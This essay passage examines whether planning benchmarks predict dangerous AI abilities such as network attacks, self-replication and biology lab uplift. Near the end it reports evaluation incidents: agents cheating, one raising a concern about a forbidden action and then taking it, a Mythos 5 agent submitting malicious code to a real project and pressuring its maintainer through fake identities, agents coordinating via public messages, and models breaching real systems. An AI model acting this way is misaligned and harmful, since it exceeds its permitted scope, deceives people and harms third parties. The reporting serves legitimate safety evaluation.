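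One of these microworlds, the Tailorshop, puts the player in charge of a shirt factory. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) had 137 students run the factory and examined how intelligence and prior knowledge related to their results. Prior knowledge is hard to keep out of a lifelike simulation because a student who already understands wages and prices has an advantage.

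Other researchers prefer much smaller systems. In MicroDYN, the most widely used test of this sort, people change a few inputs, watch what happens to the outputs and then try to bring them to target values. They then start again with another small system. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* attributes the popularity of such tests to an emphasis on classic standards of measurement, and questions whether the tests still measure complex problem solving.

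*When Less Is Less* discusses a comparison of these formats in which Greiff and colleagues related scores to school grades in science for 339 people. The figures below are partial correlations, which describe the relationship that remains after removing whatever a reasoning test could already account for:

| Test | Format | Partial correlation with science grades |
|---|---|---|
| MicroDYN | Several small systems | 0.13 |
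| MicroFIN | Several small systems | 0.22 |
| Tailorshop | One large simulated business | 0.12 |

The shirt factory did neither better nor worse than the small systems, because the gap between 0.12 and 0.22 was not statistically significant. *When Less Is Less* makes this point against Greiff and colleagues, who had concluded that the small systems appeared to be more valid than classical simulations.

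*Complex problem solving* reports that, across similar studies, MicroDYN typically explains about 5% of the variance in school grades beyond what fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) explains, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. But it argues that grades are a poor criterion for these tests, because a grade sums up a lot of varied work, teachers award it on mixed and often vague grounds, and controlling a changing system probably plays only a small part in it. A simulation could therefore be a good test of how people handle unexpected events and still predict grades badly.

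### Whether a more lifelike format improves prediction

Two comparisons suggest that adding interruptions, feedback and competing goals to a planning test does not necessarily make it a better predictor. The Tailorshop did not predict grades better than MicroDYN, and a planning rating from an assessment centre did not predict job performance better than an ability test. Both comparisons have flaws, since science grades rarely depend on reacting to surprises, and the assessment centre rating may not isolate planning.

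The errands study suggests the opposite, but it used the errands to reveal a difficulty that other tests had missed. To show that errands predict better than puzzles, researchers would have to compare both with a separate outcome, such as how well the same people manage at work over the following year. The errands also differ from a puzzle in several ways, so we can't tell whether the patients had trouble because of competing goals, the lack of reminders, or the lack of an obvious stopping point.

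The human evidence shows that a short, self-contained test can miss a serious weakness that appears when people have to manage several goals without prompting. Adding realistic features to a test seems most likely to improve its predictions when the task being predicted also involves them, as a multi-stage network attack does, but these studies don't show by how much. Researchers could find out by giving the same people a fixed planning problem, a version that changes halfway through and a version with several competing goals, then checking how well each score predicts their performance on the same later task.

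## What planning tests for language models measure

Most planning tests for language models use fixed problems, so they are closer to the Tower of London puzzle than to running errands. Researchers borrowed the format from automated planning, a branch of AI that develops programs to write plans.

### A plan for three blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the best-known of these tests, uses classical planning tasks, the simplest problems in the field of planning. In such a task, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The task also specifies an initial state and a goal, the facts that must be true at the end.

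Let pre(a) be the preconditions of an action a, add(a) the facts it makes true and del(a) the facts it makes false. The action is possible in state s only if s contains everything in pre(a), and it leads to the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

An action changes the state by removing the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when it is taken, that ends in a state containing the goal.

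In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, then put it down on the table or stack it on another block. The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B sits alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The table below shows one plan step by step.

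| Step | Action | What must be true first | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
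| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C |

A validator is a program that checks a plan in this way, and it would accept this one. Someone who tackled the two goals in the order given might instead unstack C, put it down, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B and stack B on C. The first four actions are legal and achieve the first goal. But the fifth is illegal because A is on top of B, and a block must be clear to be picked up, so the validator rejects the whole plan. It would also reject the correct plan if that plan stopped after step 4, because A would still be on the table.

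Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description has two parts, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The action of stacking one block on another could look like this:

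```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A classical planner, a program that searches for plans, does not use the meanings of the names in the file. Replacing "stack" with "overcome" throughout the file would change only that word in the plans it finds.

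### PlanBench and its renamed version

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 problems in Logistics, where trucks move packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Models must write plans, find the most efficient plan, check existing plans, and predict the state that a series of actions will produce. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34% of the Blocksworld problems, but correctly judged 59% of the plans it checked.

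One part of PlanBench tests replanning by running the first part of a plan, moving the block being held onto another block, telling the model what has changed and asking for a new plan. It doesn't test whether the model can notice the change itself, which an agent on a live network would have to do.

Valmeekam and colleagues worried that models might solve Blocksworld by remembering text about stacking things, so they made versions with the same structure but different names. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". An object that sits on another "craves" it. The accepted plan for the three blocks would begin "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". Another version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

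The new vocabulary led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse the Mystery problems on the grounds that answering them would be harmful. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) therefore left its score blank. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have made a safety filter look like an inability to plan.

### Single inferences, trips and calendars

Writing a plan involves many small judgements, and a wrong plan doesn't always show which of them was wrong. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) therefore has separate questions for seven kinds of judgement, across 13 planning domains. The examples below illustrate each kind using the three blocks.

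| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can the hand pick up A at the start? | No, C is on it |
| Progression | Is A clear after the hand unstacks C? | Yes |
| Reachability | Can A be on B while B is on A? | No |
| Action reachability | Could the hand ever stack B on A? | Yes, once C is out of the way |
| Validation | Do the first four steps of the plan reach the goal? | No, A is still on the table |
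| Justification | Could the plan leave out putting down C? | No, the hand would be full |
| Landmarks | Must A be clear at some point in every plan? | Yes |

OpenAI's o1-preview answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in 2024, but only 63% of those on validation. Random guessing would give 25%.

Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model on questions like these from eight of the domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in those domains rose from about 20% to over 90%. On PlanBench, where it had to write whole plans, its score rose from 24 to 44 on the Blocksworld problems but only from 14 to 15 on the Logistics problems. A large gain on one planning test therefore brought a modest gain or almost none on another test in the same domains. But training a model on a test's own question types is an unusual way to raise its score,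 and the two tests might agree much better across ordinary models.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on everyday problems about trips, meetings and calendars. One problem is to plan a 14-day holiday with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, where a travel day counts for both cities. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

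The flight connections come from Google Flights, but the researchers put all the information in the prompt so that they could test planning separately from tool use. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that these problems are closer to constraint satisfaction, which means finding an arrangement that meets several conditions at once. That seems right for the calendar problems in particular, because finding a free half-hour for two people doesn't involve any action that changes what they can do next.

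### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, came closer to the work of an agent. Their benchmark, from June 2026, has 4,209 cases from 22 kinds of task, some with images or video, and five settings:

- In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan, including every use of a tool, before anything happens.
- In 900 cases, it reads the record of a half-finished task, including what the tools have returned, and chooses the next one to three actions.
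- In 1,500 cases, the list of tools includes between two and ten irrelevant ones that resemble the useful ones.
- In 300 cases, an important tool has just failed and a substitute is available.
- In 400 cases, the task is impossible, perhaps because the instructions conflict or a necessary tool is missing, and the model should refuse it.

No validator exists for tasks this varied, so another language model judges each answer against a reference solution, although it may accept a different solution that works. The scores therefore depend partly on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the cases and was one of the 12 models tested.

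The table gives the results for half of the models. The last column is the average over four types of impossible task.

| Model | Whole plans correct (%) | Next steps correct (%) | Switched to the substitute tool (%) | Refused impossible tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 40.0 |
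| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 52.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

GPT-4o chose correct next steps nearly three times as often as it wrote correct whole plans, while GPT-5 did almost equally well at both. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by only 20 points on next steps but by 55 points on whole plans.

Adding irrelevant tools also lowered success on whole plans more than on next steps. On matched cases, GPT-5's success rate fell from 77% to 55% for whole plans and from 85% to 79% for next steps. An agent working at a command line always has many irrelevant tools available.

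Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a correct whole plan in about a fifth of cases, yet it was nearly the best model at replacing a broken tool. Across all 12 models, the published scores for whole plans correlate at 0.93 with those for next steps, 0.60 with those for switching to the substitute tool and 0.52 with those for refusing impossible tasks. Twelve models are too few to estimate these correlations well (the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.04 to 0.87), and several come from the same developer. Still, the results suggest that "planning" covers at least two rather different abilities, and that tests of whole plans measure another ability better than they measure recovery from failure.

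Sun and colleagues also had agents carry out some plans in simulated environments. They tested no model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, so the best current models probably score higher.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Early language models did very badly on PlanBench. A version of GPT-3 wrote valid plans for 6.8% of the Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. By 2024, the best of ten ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them, but none of the ten solved even 5% of the Mystery problems.

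Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings for names. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

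Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a validator checked the result. They then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) | Change (%) |
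|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

On the ordinary tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track at the 2023 competition. Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core, whereas the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

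The best models no longer fail at planning problems just because the problems are large. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could write the shortest possible plan for problems in which it had to find and stack more than 100 blocks. It solved about 58% of a series of problems with up to 220 such blocks. When the researchers put two of the required blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer deal with each tower separately, its success rate stayed about the same. But the share of problems for which it found a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, perhaps because it relied on a strategy suited to the simpler layout.

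More recently, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models on puzzles that required sliding numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four board. The puzzles required 10 to 40 moves and could be solved without ever moving a tile away from its target. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the puzzle in all 960 trials, writing out every move in one response without tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved it in 84% of trials and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56%.

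The best models therefore score at or near the maximum on the small PlanBench problems and these sliding puzzles, so the scores can no longer show which of those models plans better. Scores on Mystery Blocksworld and NATURAL PLAN are also close to the maximum. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, without added tools, solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, and 98% of the trip problems, 93% of the calendar problems and 84% of the meeting problems in NATURAL PLAN. In 2024, no model that Zheng and colleagues tested had reached 50% on any of the three NATURAL PLAN tasks.

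GPT-5.4 did far worse on the same tests, scoring 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and 5% on trip planning. These scores probably understate its ability, because the older GPT-5 had solved 152 of the much harder competition tasks with random names. GPT-5.4 probably reasoned less before it answered, though this is a guess. Anyone using such scores to forecast dangerous abilities would need to know whether it did, because underestimating a model's planning ability could make it look safer than it is.

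The best model solved 68% of the competition tasks, which leaves room for improvement. Evaluators can also score efficiency. When Cheng and Ling requested the shortest solution, Astra found it in 27% of trials and Opus 5.5 in 10%. But it isn't clear that efficiency is worth measuring for safety. An agent that needs 50 steps to reach a protected file is about as dangerous as one that needs 40, unless the extra steps give defenders time to notice.

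### What renaming shows

A model that plans from the stated rules should do about as well whatever the actions are called. In early tests, most 2024 models fell from respectable scores to almost zero when the actions were renamed, which looks like strong evidence that they were not planning from the rules. *EvoPlan* (2026) shows the same pattern for GPT-4o, which solved 34% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of the renamed ones.

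The strange names may have lowered GPT-4's score simply by making the text harder to follow. People would presumably also make more mistakes if a puzzle's actions were called "feast" and "succumb." Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a key that translated every Mystery term back into blocks terms. Its score rose only to 10%, compared with about 34% on the ordinary problems. Since language models are good at translating, most of the difficulty must have come from something else, perhaps from combining the translation with the planning.

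Some recent systems still do worse when the names in a problem change. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in Blocksworld problems a few at a time, without changing the solutions. The language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. But the competition results show much smaller losses in stronger models, as small as 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

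A model can still find a problem familiar after its terms are renamed. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so its Mystery vocabulary may be in training data, which is why the 2024 tests of o1-preview included new random strings. A model can also recognise a puzzle by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains despite the random names, but never the remaining four.

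The model solved seven fewer tasks both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise, so this is good evidence that the strongest models can now plan from unfamiliar rules. Bohnet and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract graph problem, with no towers or hands. Gemini 3 Pro began to fail on smaller problems than in the original version, but it still found shortest plans for many large ones.

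Planning problems with ordinary names may sometimes predict performance on dangerous tasks better than renamed ones. Real networks run well-known software with meaningful names, and an agent can legitimately use what it remembers about that software. *EvoPlan* includes a variant in which the rules use new names but the goal keeps the old ones. The classical planner Fast Downward solved none of these problems because it could not match the new names to the old ones, while GPT-4o solved 27%. Scores on renamed problems are more relevant to attacks on systems that a model has never read about.

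### What the tests leave out

In a classical planning task, the model knows every relevant fact from the start. An agent inside a network has to find out which machines exist and what they run, and what it finds may be incomplete or wrong. Its actions may also fail for no visible reason, whereas any legal move in Blocksworld succeeds. PlanBench's replanning problems and the broken tools in the Agent Planning Benchmark include surprises, but only one at a time, and the prompt describes what went wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover actions with uncertain outcomes or the need to revise beliefs as evidence comes in.

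Writing a long plan is also different from carrying out a long task. In a single response, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps for an elevator that had to deliver passengers to the right floors. It received no new information between the first step and the last. An agent that runs 1,729 commands has to read each output and remember what matters, and an early mistake may change what it sees for the rest of the task.

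The tests also supply the domain knowledge. The rules of Blocksworld fit into a paragraph, and the Agent Planning Benchmark describes each tool that the model can use. Nobody gives an attacker a complete list of a network's weaknesses and the conditions for exploiting each one. Valmeekam and colleagues mention that analysts can describe a network in this form and use planning to check whether any attack on it is possible. The analysts must first find out what the network contains, though.

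The planning program Fast Downward solves every Blocksworld problem in PlanBench, under any consistent set of names, in about a quarter of a second, but it cannot break into a computer system by itself. A perfect planning score therefore does not imply any ability to attack a network. Among language models, a high score may still help predict that ability if models that plan better are also better at the rest of an attack.

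## What end-to-end tests of dangerous tasks measure

To find out whether planning scores predict dangerous abilities, evaluators also need to measure those abilities. They test hacking by having agents attack practice networks. For autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running, they test separate parts of the task. In biology, one large experiment measured how well people did laboratory work with a language model's help.

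### Attacks on practice networks

Most short tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A cyber range tests whether the agent can combine many such skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has published some of the most detailed results, describes its ranges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The agent starts with access to the network and works without human help.

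One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

AISI records how many steps an agent completes, so a failed attempt still provides information. Without this partial credit, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The later results in the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

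| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The average of 22 steps is a little misleading because three of the ten attempts completed the whole attack. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, which is a little past halfway and only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

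Because the steps form a chain, one difficult step can also prevent an agent from attempting the rest. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems of Cooling Tower, so, as AISI points out, its failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from a result like this whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. This makes it harder to validate a planning test against such results, because even a good planning test would not be expected to predict a failure caused by missing technical skill.

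Scores on these tests are approaching the maximum. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, which would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. The Last Ones may soon be so easy that it no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another, as is already true of the small PlanBench problems.

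An agent can also complete a task in a way that the designers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a pattern in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. An agent that reaches the flag by a forbidden shortcut has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one that the designers wanted to test.

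### How long the agent may keep trying

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, and the result can depend heavily on that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

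Results on shorter tasks also depend on the token budget. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14.

Real attackers could afford such budgets. At July 2026 prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mythos Preview completed 3 in 10 attempts, but it was still improving when it reached that limit, so it could probably have completed more with a larger budget.

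Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a small budget makes models look more alike and can change how strongly their results correlate with a planning score. A reader would need to know the budget as well as the task to judge a published correlation.

AISI recommends that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets and is developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. If this works, these forecasts could compete with planning tests, though a planning test would still be safer. The first few million tokens of an attempted attack are a sample of the real task, including reading error messages and recovering from mistakes.

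### Testing replication in parts

RepliBench, which AISI introduced in 2025 to detect emerging replication abilities, splits autonomous replication into component tasks, because it would be irresponsible to test a model by letting it try to copy itself across the internet. Evaluators can set up each component in a controlled environment and score the agent on it separately. They then have to infer from these scores whether the agent could replicate autonomously.

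Passing a test of every component would not show that an agent could replicate on its own. An evaluator normally prepares the starting conditions for each test, but an agent replicating on its own would begin each stage with whatever it had produced in the previous one, including its mistakes. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes this problem in cyber tests. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must order the tasks, choose between branches or fix their own errors.

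Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the operational risk. Such tests can make an agent look too weak, because the agent might find a way around a component it failed, or a human accomplice might do that part. The conclusion is still surprising, because tests that miss failures of coordination would seem more likely to make an agent look too capable.

If replication is impossible without a certain component, an agent's failure on that component is good evidence that it could not replicate alone, provided evaluators tried hard to get its best performance. The same reasoning could apply to planning. If an attack required planning at least ten steps ahead, an agent that reliably failed to plan that far would also fail at the attack, even if high planning scores were a poor predictor of which agents would succeed.

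### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, evaluators worry mostly about people using models to acquire laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

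The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone could attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-hazardous substitutes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

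The main outcome was success at all three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) achieved this. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates that occurred without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

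The group that had the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that having the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

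#### The gap from written tests

The models had done much better on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on such tests, and leading models outscored experts on some of them. On AISI's own biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and models have scored far higher.

These scores are for models working alone, while the trial tested people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, with or without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is just above the high end of the pooled laboratory estimate. The studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the ratios are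 not strictly comparable, but models clearly seem to have helped people less with laboratory work than with computer tasks.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For one task, the models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders for that task sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

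The trial is a poor check on whether a test predicts what agents can do, because it measured people working with a model's help. Its results therefore also depended on those people's questions, judgement and manual skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A new model could therefore plan much better than its predecessor without helping novices achieve much more.

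Participants could also switch between models from three companies, so the trial gives one estimate for all the models together. To correlate planning scores with laboratory success across models, researchers would need a separate group of novices for each model. With 20 models and 77 people per group, that would take 1,540 novices.

The trial offers a small comparison, in people, between an abstract test and a practical task. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). The estimate was similar in the group with models (1.84) but less certain. How much people used the models did not predict success.

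The pooled estimate of 1.4 is for models from mid-2025. Models have since improved greatly, and people have had more practice using them, so the benefit today could be considerably larger.

### How unreliable results lower a correlation

Ten attempts are too few to measure a completion rate well. If an agent finishes three of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's reported result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also rose from two completions in ten to three in a later report. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier figure.

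Random variation like this lowers the correlation with a planning score, just as disagreement between supervisors does in the personnel studies. Psychologists correct for it by dividing by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which here is the share of the variance in completion rates that comes from real differences between models. To forecast the observed correlation from the true one, we multiply instead:

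$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the criterion}}$$

Suppose that five models have true completion rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The variance of these rates is 0.02. For a model with true rate p, a single attempt adds random variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.19 across the five models. Averaging ten attempts reduces this to 0.019, so

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.019} \approx 0.51$$

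If the true correlation is 0.70, we should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.70 × √0.51 ≈ 0.50. We would expect only about 0.22 with one attempt per model, and about 0.67 with a hundred. At $85 an attempt, a hundred attempts would cost $8,500 per model, a modest sum for a government institute or a large developer, so random error is one of the easier problems to fix.

Evaluators would need more ranges, not just more attempts on the same one, to learn whether the models would rank in the same order on a different network. AISI has so few ranges that it treats its comparisons on them as weaker evidence than those on its short tasks. The formula also accounts only for random errors. A token limit that holds back newer models more than older ones introduces a systematic error, which could make the correlation too low or too high.

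### What a practice network leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable score on a range would not measure harm. AISI's published ranges have no defenders who respond to the attack and no defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

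These simplifications make the attack easier than a real one. AISI's token limits and simple harness make it harder, because a determined attacker could spend more and build better tools. We therefore can't treat a completion rate as an upper or lower limit on what an agent could do to a real company.

The correlation with planning might also change if the tests included defenders. Planning could become more important, because an agent that has to avoid detection must consider how visible each action is. Or success might depend mostly on detailed knowledge of the security software. AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, which could help settle this.

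More realistic targets can make a test less reliable. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that planted or already documented weaknesses make a test repeatable but limit what it can measure. When agents instead look for new weaknesses in real systems, the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator's setup and luck. Once someone has disclosed a weakness, evaluators can no longer use its discovery as a clean test.

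The laboratory trial made similar compromises. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These simplifications probably made success more likely than it would be for someone working alone, but only nine of 153 people completed the three central tasks.

### The test that reached a real software project

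In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their best. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. The agent also invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of discovering this, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

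Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI suspects that this encouraged agents to go out of bounds, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also did so in some runs with the right instructions. The error also affects the scores, because an agent that fails when given the wrong instructions may still be able to carry out the attack.

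The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts and files that the first agent had left behind. The reliability calculation above assumes that each attempt starts fresh, but here one attempt could help the next.

AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation on 23 October. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

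The finding concerns restraint rather than ability, but it clearly shows that the answer to a short question can fail to predict what an agent does during a long task. A planning test might fail in the same way. For example, a model might leave an illegal move out of a written plan but make it when no permitted route seems to work.

Tests other than AISI's have also reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. All four evaluations came from the same outside partner. Each time, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access to the open internet.

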